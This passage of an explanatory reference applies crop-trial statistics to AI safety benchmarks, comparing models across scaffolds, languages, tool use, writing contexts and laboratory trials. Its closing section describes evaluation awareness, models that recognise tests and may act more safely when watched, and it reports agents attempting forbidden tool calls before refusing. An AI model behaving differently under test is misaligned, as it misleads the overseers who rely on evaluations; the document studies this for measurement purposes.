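Map-reduce made Opus much more sycophantic and Llama much less, but a developer who looked only at the last row would conclude that it has no effect on sycophancy. Opus's lead over Llama shrinks from 38.0 points to 2.4, but Opus stays ahead, so this is a non-crossover interaction. There is a crossover between Opus and GPT-5.2, because Opus leads by 6.5 points with direct access and trails by 13.6 with map-reduce. With about 500 answers per cell, the squares in the Gail–Simon test are about 4 and 19, both above the critical value of 2.71. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, although this pair is one of ten that an analyst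 could have picked.

Gringras looked for a cause in the sub-questions the models wrote for themselves. When Opus's sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, only 18.7% of its final answers were non-sycophantic, compared with 46.0% when they didn't. Opus's sub-questions mentioned them on half of the items, and Llama's on a quarter. Perhaps Opus split up the task more thoroughly and so repeated the user's opinions to itself more often. But the analysis was exploratory, and the items that drew such mentions may have been more likely to elicit sycophancy anyway.

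Gringras also calculated a generalizability coefficient for the five models with complete data, treating both the set-ups and the benchmarks as samples from a wider range. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. More than half of the variation in the calculation came from models doing relatively better on some benchmarks than on others. Gringras projects that eight set-ups and twelve benchmarks would raise the coefficient to only 0.51.

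The estimate is very sensitive to which data are included. It was 0.00 before the exclusions, which removed about 4% of the answers, and it rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark. Gringras concludes that a single combined safety score is not a sound basis for deciding whether to release a model. This follows from the width of the interval, but the trial does not show that the ranking is unreliable, since the interval also includes values that educational testers would consider good.

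### The safety rates as a variety trial

Gringras reports each model's safety rate in each set-up, averaged over the benchmarks. Breeders would treat these rates as cell means and split them into main effects and interaction. The analysis below is this reference's own calculation from the published rates. It leaves out Gemini, whose average looks too high because it excludes the hardest benchmark. The interaction is in brackets.

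| | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce | Model mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | 70.2 (+0.9) | 71.2 (+2.3) | 70.8 (+2.4) | 55.1 (−5.7) | 66.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4 (+0.4) | 72.6 (+0.1) | 69.5 (−2.5) | 66.5 (+2.1) | 70.5 |
| Llama 4 | 67.0 (−4.3) | 69.4 (−1.4) | 70.8 (+0.5) | 67.9 (+5.2) | 68.8 |
| Mistral | 72.9 (+0.7) | 70.1 (−1.6) | 69.0 (−2.2) | 66.8 (+3.2) | 69.7 |
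| Opus 4.6 | 85.2 (+2.2) | 83.2 (+0.7) | 83.9 (+1.9) | 69.7 (−4.7) | 80.5 |
| Set-up mean | 73.7 | 73.3 | 72.8 | 65.2 | 71.3 |

For Opus with map-reduce, for example, the interaction is 69.7 − (80.5 − 6.1) = −4.7.

To compare the sizes of the effects, an analyst squares them and adds them up over all 20 cells:

- Models: 4 × (4.4² + 0.8² + 2.5² + 1.6² + 9.2²) ≈ 457
- Set-ups: 5 × (2.5² + 2.0² + 1.5² + 6.1²) ≈ 247
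- Interaction: the sum of the 20 squared numbers in brackets ≈ 152

(The totals use unrounded effects.) Models account for about 53% of the variation, set-ups for 29% and interaction for 18%. Each cell averages roughly 2,600 answers, so sampling error should contribute no more than about 10 of the 152. The same models would therefore show most of this interaction again on similar questions.

Each model's slope and ecovalence describe its part in the interaction.

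| | Slope | Ecovalence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | 1.91 | 44 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.69 | 11 |
| Llama 4 | 0.11 | 47 |
| Mistral | 0.51 | 18 |
| Opus 4.6 | 1.78 | 31 |

Llama has the largest ecovalence and so the lowest dynamic stability, but its rate stays between 67.0% and 70.8%, the narrowest range of the five. It resembles the disease-resistant variety in a trial of susceptible ones. Opus has a steep slope because its high rate has the most room to fall, but its rate is still the highest in every set-up. A developer who required 80% safe answers could use Opus in three of the set-ups and none of the five models in the fourth.

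The slopes depend almost entirely on one set-up, map-reduce. Direct access, ReAct and the critic have means within a point of each other, so each model's line in effect joins its average in those three set-ups to its rate with map-reduce. Opus falls 14.4 points, from 84.1% to 69.7%, while the average across models falls 8.1 points, from 73.3% to 65.2%, which gives Opus a slope of about 1.78.

AMMI shows the same pattern. The first axis accounts for 84% of the interaction sum of squares. Its scores are 0.32 for direct access, 0.26 for ReAct, 0.29 for the critic and −0.87 for map-reduce, so it almost exactly contrasts map-reduce with the other three set-ups. In a table this small, the first axis would account for more than half even if the interaction were pure noise, but the contrast is too large for sampling error to explain.

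Without map-reduce, models account for 94% of the variation across the other three set-ups, set-ups for 0.5% and interaction for 5%. A tester who had chosen only those three would have reported that scaffolds hardly matter. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which splits medical benchmark scores in a similar way, calls the sum of the set-up effect and the interaction the harness share, harness being another word for scaffold. In Gringras's rates, this share is 47% with map-reduce and 6% without it.

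### The ranking of the five models

Llama ranks fifth with direct access and second with map-reduce, while Opus stays first. Llama's rate rises by only 0.9 points, and it climbs because the three models between it and Opus drop below it. Its second place is uncertain because it leads Mistral by only 1.1 points and GPT-5.2 by 1.4, each about one standard error. The reversal between Llama and DeepSeek is better supported. Llama trails DeepSeek by 3.2 points with direct access (about 2.5 standard errors) and leads it by 12.8 points with map-reduce (more than nine standard errors).

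The same sums of squares give an estimate of the heritability of a variety mean. The sum for models divided by its degrees of freedom is 457/4 = 114, and the sum for interaction is 152/12 = 12.7, so the estimate is 1 − 12.7/114, or 0.89. Under the usual assumptions, the 95% interval runs from 0.54 to 0.99. This estimate is much higher than Gringras's 0.251, mainly because it treats the four benchmarks as fixed and concerns only whether the ranking would hold in other set-ups.

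It also depends on one model, Opus. Without Opus, the figure for models drops to 10.0 and the figure for interaction is 12.5, so the estimate is zero. The averages of the other four models differ no more than we would expect from the interaction alone. The trial is therefore good evidence that Opus scores best on this mixture of questions, but almost no evidence about which model comes second.

### Shares of individual answers

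Gringras's own breakdown of the variation seems to contradict these figures. It attributes 15.1% to the benchmark, 1.5% to the model, 0.5% to the scaffold, 0.5% to the interaction between model and scaffold, and 77.6% to the residual. A reader who sees the 0.5% for scaffolds might assume that testers can ignore them.

The difference arises because Gringras's shares describe variation between individual answers, each of which is either safe (1) or unsafe (0). When about 74% of answers are safe, their variance is 0.74 × 0.26, or about 1,940 in squared percentage points. The four set-ups have average rates of 75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%, and the variance of these averages is only 8.6. Dividing 8.6 by 1,940 gives 0.4%, close to the published share. A loss of seven points is a tiny part of the variation between individual answers, even though it affects one question in 14.

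Averaging 2,600 answers divides the variance from their individual scatter by 2,600, so almost none of it remains in the table of averages. The benchmark effect disappears too, because every average covers the same four benchmarks. The remaining variation comes from the model, the set-up and their interaction. Their published shares of 1.5%, 0.5% and 0.5% are in the ratio 60:20:20, fairly close to the 53:29:18 in the analysis above. The two calculations treat Gemini differently, so they shouldn't match exactly.

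Leaderboards for AI agents show the same pattern. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), task difficulty accounts for about 33% of the variation, benchmark for 26% and the residual for 24%. Those differences in difficulty affect whether a model meets a safety threshold, but not which model to choose.

### The missing answer options

Interaction in a table of scores may come from the models or from how testers measure them. Suppose a combine harvester with its cutter set too high misses some of the ears on short varieties. The recorded yields will show an interaction between variety and harvester, although the harvester had no effect on how the plants grew.

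Map-reduce may have had a similar fault. Most of the questions were multiple choice, but the calls that answered the sub-questions rarely included the options, so the model was in effect answering a different question from the one the program would score. Gringras logged 150 map-reduce runs, about half of which began with a question that had options. Markers for those options appeared in 8 of the 423 calls that answered sub-questions.

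To test this, Gringras reran 200 items from BBQ and TruthfulQA with the options put back into every call and a note to consider them.

| | Safe answers out of 200, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of the loss recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
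| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The recovered shares are imprecise (the interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 4% to 67%), so the effect on the interaction is easier to see in the losses themselves. With ordinary map-reduce, the losses ranged from 7.5 to 30.5 percentage points. Restoring the options lowered the range to between 1.5 and 10.5 points and cut the variance between models by about five sixths. On these items, the missing options seem to have caused most of the interaction between models and map-reduce.

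The added note changed the prompt as well as restoring the options, so it may have helped in other ways. The test also left out the sycophancy benchmark, where Opus and Llama moved in opposite directions, so it can't show whether those shifts have the same cause.

Gringras points out that the loss is still real for anyone who runs these benchmarks through this scaffold. A company that uses map-reduce to sort documents into fixed categories could lose its categories in the same way. Summarising long reports involves no answer options, so the drop of 7.3 points is very weak evidence of how map-reduce would affect that work.

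### Multiple-choice and open-ended questions

Gringras also compared multiple-choice and open-ended formats without splitting up the questions. Five models answered 220 items in both formats. The share of safe answers was higher in open-ended form on all three safety benchmarks, by 4.8 points on BBQ, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on sycophancy. On MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, it was 9.2 points lower.

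For sycophancy, the effect of the format varied widely between models. The table gives percentages of non-sycophantic answers.

| | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 60.0 | +2.9 |
| Opus 4.6 | 42.1 | 75.0 | +32.9 |
| DeepSeek | 32.1 | 48.6 | +16.4 |
| Mistral | 22.1 | 53.6 | +31.4 |
| Llama 4 | 15.0 | 29.3 | +14.3 |

On a subset of only 70 items, GPT-5.2 came first in multiple choice and Opus came first in open-ended form, each by 15 points, so a tester might be able to change the winner just by removing the letters A and B. But on the full set of 500 multiple-choice items with direct access, Opus beat GPT-5.2 by 6.5 points, so GPT-5.2's first place may be partly due to which 70 items Gringras chose. That choice is less likely to explain why Opus gained more than GPT-5.2 from the open-ended format, because both formats used the same items.

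The grading changed along with the format. A program read the multiple-choice letters, while an AI model judged the open-ended answers, and a lenient judge would raise the open-ended scores. An AI audit of 30 answers from BBQ found no leniency, but no human regraded the answers. Grading can create findings of this kind. In an earlier version of the study, Gringras identified refusals by searching for keywords. Switching to an AI judge reversed or greatly reduced several apparent effects, including a 14-point drop for DeepSeek that became a 4-point rise.

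Other researchers have found that format affects safety results. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, report that two small models almost never refuse hazardous questions in multiple-choice form, including ones they usually refuse when the options are removed. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, tested whether models give in when their answers are challenged. Moving an instruction to reply with a single letter from the challenge to the original question made one small model give in 19.0 points more often and another 7.8 points less often. The test had only 36 items and the wording also changed slightly, but the difference between the models was statistically significant. So the layout of a prompt can produce an interaction that looks like a difference in character between two models.

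### Interaction that does not depend on the options

Some of the interaction remains even when no part of the question is lost. Gringras ran 300 BBQ items through a chain of four calls and changed only the wording of the review instructions. With minimal instructions, every model's accuracy stayed within four points of its accuracy with direct access. With instructions to look aggressively for bias, accuracy fell by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. The number of calls was the same, so the models must differ in how they respond to the instructions.

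Even this is not clearly a difference in safety. Most of the loss came from items whose passage gives the answer. Under pressure to avoid bias, models more often replied that they couldn't tell. Mistral had become too cautious, and on these items BBQ marks "can't tell" as wrong, just as it does a prejudiced answer.

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, provide better evidence because their requests were open-ended and plainly harmful. They tested GPT-5.2 and three later OpenAI models in five scaffolds designed for scientific work. One scaffold raised the share of requests that got a harmful answer by 70 percentage points for GPT-5.2 but did not change it for GPT-6-Luna. Another scaffold made almost no difference to any of the four models. The study used 50 requests, all about chemistry, and one AI model did all the grading, but a 70-point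 effect is too large for these limitations to explain, so the interaction between model and scaffold is real in this case. It is also larger than any in Gringras's pooled rates.

Scaffolds also affect rankings of ability. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o tied with one rival under one scaffold, tied with the other under a second, and came last of the three models under a third. But with only 15 tasks, each task is worth almost seven points, so some of those changes may be noise.

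### Limits of the set-ups and the benchmarks

Three of Gringras's four set-ups gave the same result, and a breeder would hesitate to draw conclusions about a region from four sites with that pattern. The set-ups are also simple versions of what companies use. The ReAct scaffold had no access to the internet or outside documents, and the models used its tools in only about a quarter of the runs. Its near-zero effect may not carry over to an agent that reads web pages and sends emails.

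Different versions of map-reduce can affect a model differently, so a scaffold's label is a poor guide to its effect. In a small test with 50 BBQ items, DeepSeek lost 28 points with Gringras's version and 4 with a version built in LangChain, a widely used software toolkit. In the LangChain version, each call also received the original question.

Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Many small decisions about prompts and how to read answers could have favoured Opus without anyone noticing. Without Opus, the average loss from map-reduce falls from 7.3 points to 5.6, so the finding of a loss doesn't depend on Opus. But Opus's lead over the other models, which accounts for nearly all the reliability of the ranking, needs to be confirmed with software built another way.

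The choice of benchmarks is the main limit on the conclusions. They cover bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and refusals. Gringras calls them proxies and distinguishes them from measures of dangerous abilities or deliberate deception, which the trial did not include. The average also depends on how many questions come from each benchmark. TruthfulQA and BBQ, the two benchmarks on which map-reduce made results worse, supply more than 60% of the questions. Giving refusals more weight would make map-reduce look better on the same data.

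*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) calls such scores a proxy of a proxy, because a benchmark reduces an idea like harm to a set of prompts and then reduces the answers to a number. In that review, 68% of safety benchmarks consist of isolated questions with a single reply. All four of Gringras's benchmarks are of this kind, so the trial varied the software around the model but not the length of the conversation or the stakes of the task.

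## Shifts in AI results with task, language and autonomy

Gringras kept the questions the same and changed the software around each model. Other researchers have changed what the model writes, the language of the request, or whether the model can take actions as well as reply. Such a change can produce a shift common to all models, an interaction or a change of rank. To tell these apart, researchers need to test at least two models in both contexts and report each model's results separately. Many studies test one model or average over several, so they can show only a common shift.

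### Preferences in five writing tasks

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) studied whether the preferences a model expresses depend on what it is writing. They asked five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Small 4, Qwen3-30B and two sizes of Llama) to choose between two options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. A line before the question named the writing task, and a line after it told the model to reason within that task before answering A or B. In a fifth condition, which they call neutral, the model got only the question. They presented each pair of options in both orders, with 10 or 20 repeats, and collected more than 1.2 million choices.

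In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six questions. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has better vibes, and two were more factual, on democracy and life expectancy. Trhlik and colleagues tested every pair of contexts for each model and question, making 300 comparisons, and found a significant difference in country preferences in 37% of them. The share was 40% for matters of taste and 31% for the more factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most differences, 33 out of 60, and the smallest Llama model had the fewest, 15.

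They then changed only the prompt's wording or the temperature, which controls how random the output is, for the larger Llama model. Paraphrases changed its preferences significantly in 3 of 30 comparisons (10%) and temperature in 8 of 150 (5%), whereas the writing context had done so in 22 of 60 (37%). At the usual significance level, about 5% of comparisons would appear significant by chance, so temperature had no detectable effect, and the result for paraphrases isn't clearly above chance either. Earlier researchers had relied on checks like these when they described such preferences as stable.

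The 37% is the share of tests that were significant, which would rise with more repeats, so it doesn't measure how far the preferences moved. The change in the gap in average rank between Global North and Global South countries is a better measure. Between contexts, this gap changed by an average of 1.9 places on matters of taste but only 0.4 on factual questions. All five models leaned further towards the South than their own average when writing a vlog, and further towards the North when given only the question, so that part of the effect is a shift common to all of them.

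The second experiment used 50 outcomes, including sums of money, a death averted in a particular region, 100 dogs saved and a nuclear war. Trhlik and colleagues estimated a utility (μ) for each outcome with Thurstone's model of choice:

**chance of choosing A over B = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)]**

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and σ is larger for outcomes where the model's choices are less consistent. "No change" has a utility of zero in every context.

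The order of the 50 outcomes was very stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. Outcomes moved 2.5 places on average. The high correlation is partly due to the wide range of outcomes, since nuclear war ranked near the bottom for every model. About 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. In Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices, preventing an AI system from modifying and copying itself ranked above averting a death in six of seven world regions for a school essay, in two regions for a vlog, and in none for the other three contexts.

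Exchange rates between outcomes, which are ratios of their utilities (such as how much money is worth one life), varied more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate among the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, and for money against human life it was 1.89 times. Some of this is estimation error, because five noisy estimates would differ even if the true rate were constant. Ratios also become erratic when a utility is close to zero, which may be why the top 5% of pairs shifted 38-fold or more. When Qwen had to answer without reasoning first, the median shift fell to 1.36-fold, so reasoning within a context seems to amplify the context's effect.

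It isn't clear whether these shifts reflect changes in a model's own values, because Trhlik and colleagues did not separate a change in preferences from a change in what the model predicts the user wants to read. A student also argues differently in a school essay than on Reddit. The changes in rank are also between outcomes within one model. They show that a preference measured in one context may not hold in another, but not that models change rank relative to each other.

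### A prompt with no stated context

A bare question is itself a context, so it can't serve as a neutral baseline for measuring the effects of other contexts. When the prompt doesn't specify a task, the model still writes in some default style for some reader. Trhlik and colleagues found that this default was formal and essay-like, with more hedging than in any other context. In the second experiment, outcomes moved 2.7 places on average between the neutral context and the others, compared with 3.0 for Reddit and about 2.3 for each of the other three.

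The bare question is itself a particular context, just as a British wheat plot without fungicide is a particular environment with its own diseases. If a tester measures every other context as a departure from the bare question, any peculiarity of the bare question will appear as a shift in all the others. The breeders' additive model avoids this by measuring each environment from the average of all of them.

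### Nine models ranked on eleven traits

Trhlik and colleagues also compared models with one another in an exploratory experiment. Nine models each wrote 2,500 texts on 100 topics, spread over the same five contexts. Software scored each text for six emotions and five personality traits, relative to a fixed reference text on the same topic.

Kendall's W, which measures agreement between the five rankings of models, averaged 0.66 across the traits and ranged from 0.36 for fear to 0.90 for surprise. W is 1 when all the rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. For five rankings, a W of 0.66 corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.58. The neutral and news rankings agreed best with the others, so the bare question is not always an unusual context.

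On average, models and contexts each accounted for 40% of the variation among the cell means, and their interaction accounted for 20%. The method applied to Gringras's rates gives a trait with those shares a heritability of about 0.58 when testers use one context and 0.88 when they average all five. For the trait of fear, heritability is only about 0.44 even when they average all five.

These changes of rank are real, but they are mostly between models with almost equal scores. The median difference from the reference text was 0.3 percentage points, and the largest was 8. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that such rankings are noisier than they look, and that the models' behaviour barely changed.

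### Safety in other languages

In a joint exercise in early 2025, public bodies from eight countries and the European Union tested whether AI safeguards hold in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The exercise began with 699 English prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model out of its safeguards). Translators turned these into more than 6,000 new prompts, and speakers of each language judged whether the models' answers were acceptable.

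The report doesn't identify which model got which results. Model A gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and model B 73.7%. Both stayed within about 10 to 15% of their English results in every language and did slightly worse in most other languages than in English, which is a modest shift common to both. But in Kiswahili the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on some kinds of harm, compared with an average gap of about 11 points, which suggests a model-specific interaction. The 31-point gap is the largest of several and comes from a single run, so it probably overstates the interaction.

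The exercise also shows that measurement can create an apparent effect of language. An AI grader disagreed with the human judges on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu ones, but on no more than 5% of answers in four of the ten languages. One model passed a French test only because it decoded a cipher wrongly and so never reached the forbidden question. Another model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English.

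Two models are too few to say much about rankings. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scored 14 models on 670 prompts in English and 670 in each of three other languages. It reports scores for English and for all four languages together, which is enough to calculate the average for the other three.

| | English | Other three languages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.49 |
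| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Across all 14 models, scores dropped by an average of about 0.03 outside English, but the drops had a standard deviation of about 0.06, so the interaction was larger than the common shift. The top four models and the bottom one kept their ranks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from sixth to joint twelfth. Its reversal with DeepSeek V3.2 is probably real, since the gaps between the two models are about 6 and 2.5 standard errors, though this is the most striking of many pairs. An AI model did the grading here too, so some of the interaction could come from the grader.

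The direction of the shift also depends on the model. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) covered 61 model configurations and found that English was the least safe language for 19 to 22 of them, depending on the reference language in the analysis. The kind of failure can differ too. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), one model refused fewer harmful requests outside English. Another, Qwen2.5-7B, refused about as many harmful requests as in English, but its refusals of harmless ones rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% in other languages.

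The institutes' next exercise, in July 2025, moved from chat to agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two models in nine languages, with simulated tools and tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. On some harmless tasks, an agent failed if it did something harmful or couldn't use the tools. A lower pass rate in Telugu could therefore mean less caution or less skill. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no later joint exercise.

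### Chat and the use of tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, put 384 harmful requests to five open models, first in plain chat and then with access to tools for tasks such as placing trades or retrieving patient records. A program checked each tool call against 20 rules, such as a ban on requesting protected data.

| | Refused in chat | Made no forbidden call with tools |
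| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 71% |
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 46% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 65% |

The models' ranking changes almost completely between chat and tool use. Qwen refused 32 percentage points more often than Mistral in chat but made forbidden calls 19 points more often with tools, and both gaps are too large to be due to chance. Command R's first place with tools is less impressive because it also called a tool on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

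Gupta and colleagues conclude that chat tests overestimate the safety of agents. Their main evidence is that 10% to 52% of the requests a model refused in chat led to a forbidden call when it had tools. That measure counts requests that went from safe to unsafe but not the reverse. In the table, three of the five models have a higher percentage with tools. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, though, because a model that gives harmful advice without calling a tool counts as safe in the column with tools. The prompts also differed, since those used with tools asked for specific tools by name. The study is good evidence that the models' ranking changes between the two tests, but weaker evidence of a general shift towards unsafe behaviour.

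In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six larger models as agents in six fields, including finance, law and medicine. They kept the tools and requests the same and changed the end of the system prompt. One version added nothing, another told the model to check that each action was authorised, and a third encouraged it to use tools freely. The table gives the percentage of runs with no forbidden call.

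| | Nothing added | Safety reminder | Encouragement to use tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 |

This table shows all three kinds of effect. The safety reminder produced a common shift, raising every model's rate, by 28 points on average. It also produced an interaction, since the increase was 42 points for GPT-5.2 and 15 for Claude. The ranking changed too. DeepSeek was last with two of the system prompts and second with the third, trailing GPT-5.2 by 35 points after a safety reminder and leading it by 34 after encouragement. Even if only the 84 distinct prompts behind each figure count as independent, both gaps are about five standard errors. Models account for 51% of the variation in the table, system prompts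 for 33% and interaction for 15%, close to the 53%, 29% and 18% in Gringras's rates.

DeepSeek rose because it used tools in fewer runs, even though the prompt encouraged it to use them. It made no calls in 35% of those runs, compared with 7% when nothing was added to the prompt. When it did use a tool after encouragement, it avoided forbidden calls in only 22% of runs. Cartagena and Teixeira argue that Claude's lead also comes mostly from avoiding tools, since all six models avoided forbidden calls at similar rates (11% to 24%) in runs with at least one call and nothing added to the prompt. But refusing a harmful request without using a tool is often the right response, and this comparison excludes those refusals. To separate caution from inactivity, testers need to know how often each model uses its tools on harmless requests.

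Models sometimes attempted a forbidden tool call and then refused the request in the same run. When encouraged to use tools, GPT-5.2 refused in its final message in 266 runs, but it had already attempted a forbidden call in 211 (79%) of them. A tester who read only the final message would have marked all 266 as safe. Claude attempted a forbidden call in 7% of the runs where it refused.

The field of work affected the models more uniformly. With nothing added to the prompt, all six did best on personnel and legal tasks. On average, they avoided forbidden calls in 56% of personnel tasks and 54% of legal tasks, but only 20% of education tasks. A developer could therefore learn from testing any one of the six that education needs more attention.

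Neither study involved long autonomous work. Gupta and colleagues never executed the calls, and Cartagena and Teixeira allowed at most ten turns and used mock tools, which a model may detect as signs of a test.

### Written tests and laboratory work

AI developers worry that a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, and models have done well on written tests of relevant knowledge. A co-author of a later laboratory trial wrote for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that beginners with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate on written and computer-based tasks as beginners with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

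Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this help carries over to a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models, with the models' safety filters off. Over eight weeks, the participants spent 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that represent the steps of making a virus. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

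Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that is not significant (P = 0.759). Results for single tasks were slightly more favourable to AI. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059), and the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A pooled analysis of the tasks estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

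So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed useful help from AI. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of people to finish with AI and 12% without, and both figures were much too high.

In the breeders' terms, AI access and plain internet access are two varieties, and the written tests and this laboratory trial are two environments. The gap between the varieties is about fourfold on the written tests and 1.4-fold in the laboratory. Those ratios differ by more than sampling error would explain, so there is probably an interaction, but accuracy on questions and success at the bench are different measures. There is no evidence of a crossover, because the internet group led on the core tasks by only one person.

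The trial can't show whether one AI model's performance drops more than another's between written tests and the laboratory. Participants could switch freely between models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so the result is an average over all of them. The trial also used the models of mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. METR's author recommends running such trials about twice a year to check what the written tests imply, and warns that participants may be slow to learn how to use a model effectively.

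Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, found another gap between test scores and practical results, and reported separate figures for each model. They had 16 models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons, then compared the ratings with trained observers' ratings and with how much the pupils went on to learn. The models agreed with one another more than with the observers, and their ratings were often negatively correlated with the pupils' progress. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the error. Noise in the measure of progress accounts for part of the rest and affects every model's result alike, but it can't explain why the models' ratings agree. Most of the problem is therefore common to all 16 models, so a school could not avoid it by picking the best one. Combining the models by keeping only their unanimous ratings made the match with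 pupils' progress worse.

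## Models that recognise a test

Unlike a wheat plant, an AI model may recognise that it is in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and act on it.

In breeders' terms, being tested is an environmental factor present in every test and absent in ordinary use. Breeders would face the same problem if every trial site had irrigation and no farm did. Adding more irrigated sites would average out differences in soil and weather, but the trials would still overestimate farm yields and favour varieties that need a lot of water.

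### Why more tests do not remove the effect

A model's average over several test contexts has these parts:

**test average = average in use + shared effect of testing + the model's own response to testing + (other interaction and error, averaged over contexts)**

Only the last part shrinks as testers add contexts. The shared effect can raise every model's score above a safety threshold that none of them meets in deployment, and differences in how the models respond to being tested can change their ranking.

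The earlier heritability example had V(G) = 4, V(GE) = 6 and V(error) = 20. Suppose the models' responses to being tested account for 2 of the 6 units of V(GE), and testers run each context three times.

| Test contexts | Reliability estimated from the tests | Share of variation that persists in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| 80 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.67 |

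With unlimited contexts, the tests would agree perfectly, yet a third of the variation between models would come from differences in how they respond to testing. Evaluators can't detect this from the tests alone, just as a breeder who uses only one site can't separate a variety's general merit from its fit to that site.

The error for a single model depends on both recognition and behaviour. Suppose a model treats a share *a* of tests as tests and a share *b* of real uses as tests, and its rate of safe behaviour rises by *d* percentage points whenever it does so. Then:

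**overestimate of safety = (a − b) × d**

If *a* is 0.9, *b* is 0.2 and *d* is 10, the tests overestimate safety by 7 points. A model that recognises every test but doesn't change its behaviour has a *d* of zero, so its scores are unbiased. The model's written comments about being tested are evidence about *a*, but they are not a term in the formula.

### Telling tests from real use

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use when asked. Each model read 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, then answered up to five questions about each, such as whether the conversation came from a benchmark. Each transcript's score was the share of the model's answers that pointed to a test. The main measure is the chance that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one, with ties counted as half. Guessing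 gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model did best of each company's models. All 12 models date from April 2025 to March 2026, so current models may well do better.

Part of this ability may come from recognising a transcript's format. About 76% of the test transcripts were chats, compared with 56% of the real ones, and the rest were sessions of an agent working on a task. A model that labelled every chat a test and everything else real would score about 0.60 from format alone.

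Models also differ in what they treat as evidence of a test. One transcript included a request for a profit-and-loss spreadsheet and a mention that the final message would be graded. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the grading as a clear sign of a test, while GPT-5.4 classed the request as an ordinary business task. If models act on such judgements, the same test could change one model's behaviour and not another's, which would be an interaction.

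In a further experiment, six models read real coding sessions, about 50 produced by each of the six, and judged how much they resembled real use. The model that produced a session accounted for 11% of the variation in judgements, even though all the sessions were real. The model doing the judging accounted for 27%, the interaction between the two for 3%, and the residual for 58%. All six judges found sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. This was mainly due to its writing style, since the pattern reversed when the judges wrote their own replies to the same users.

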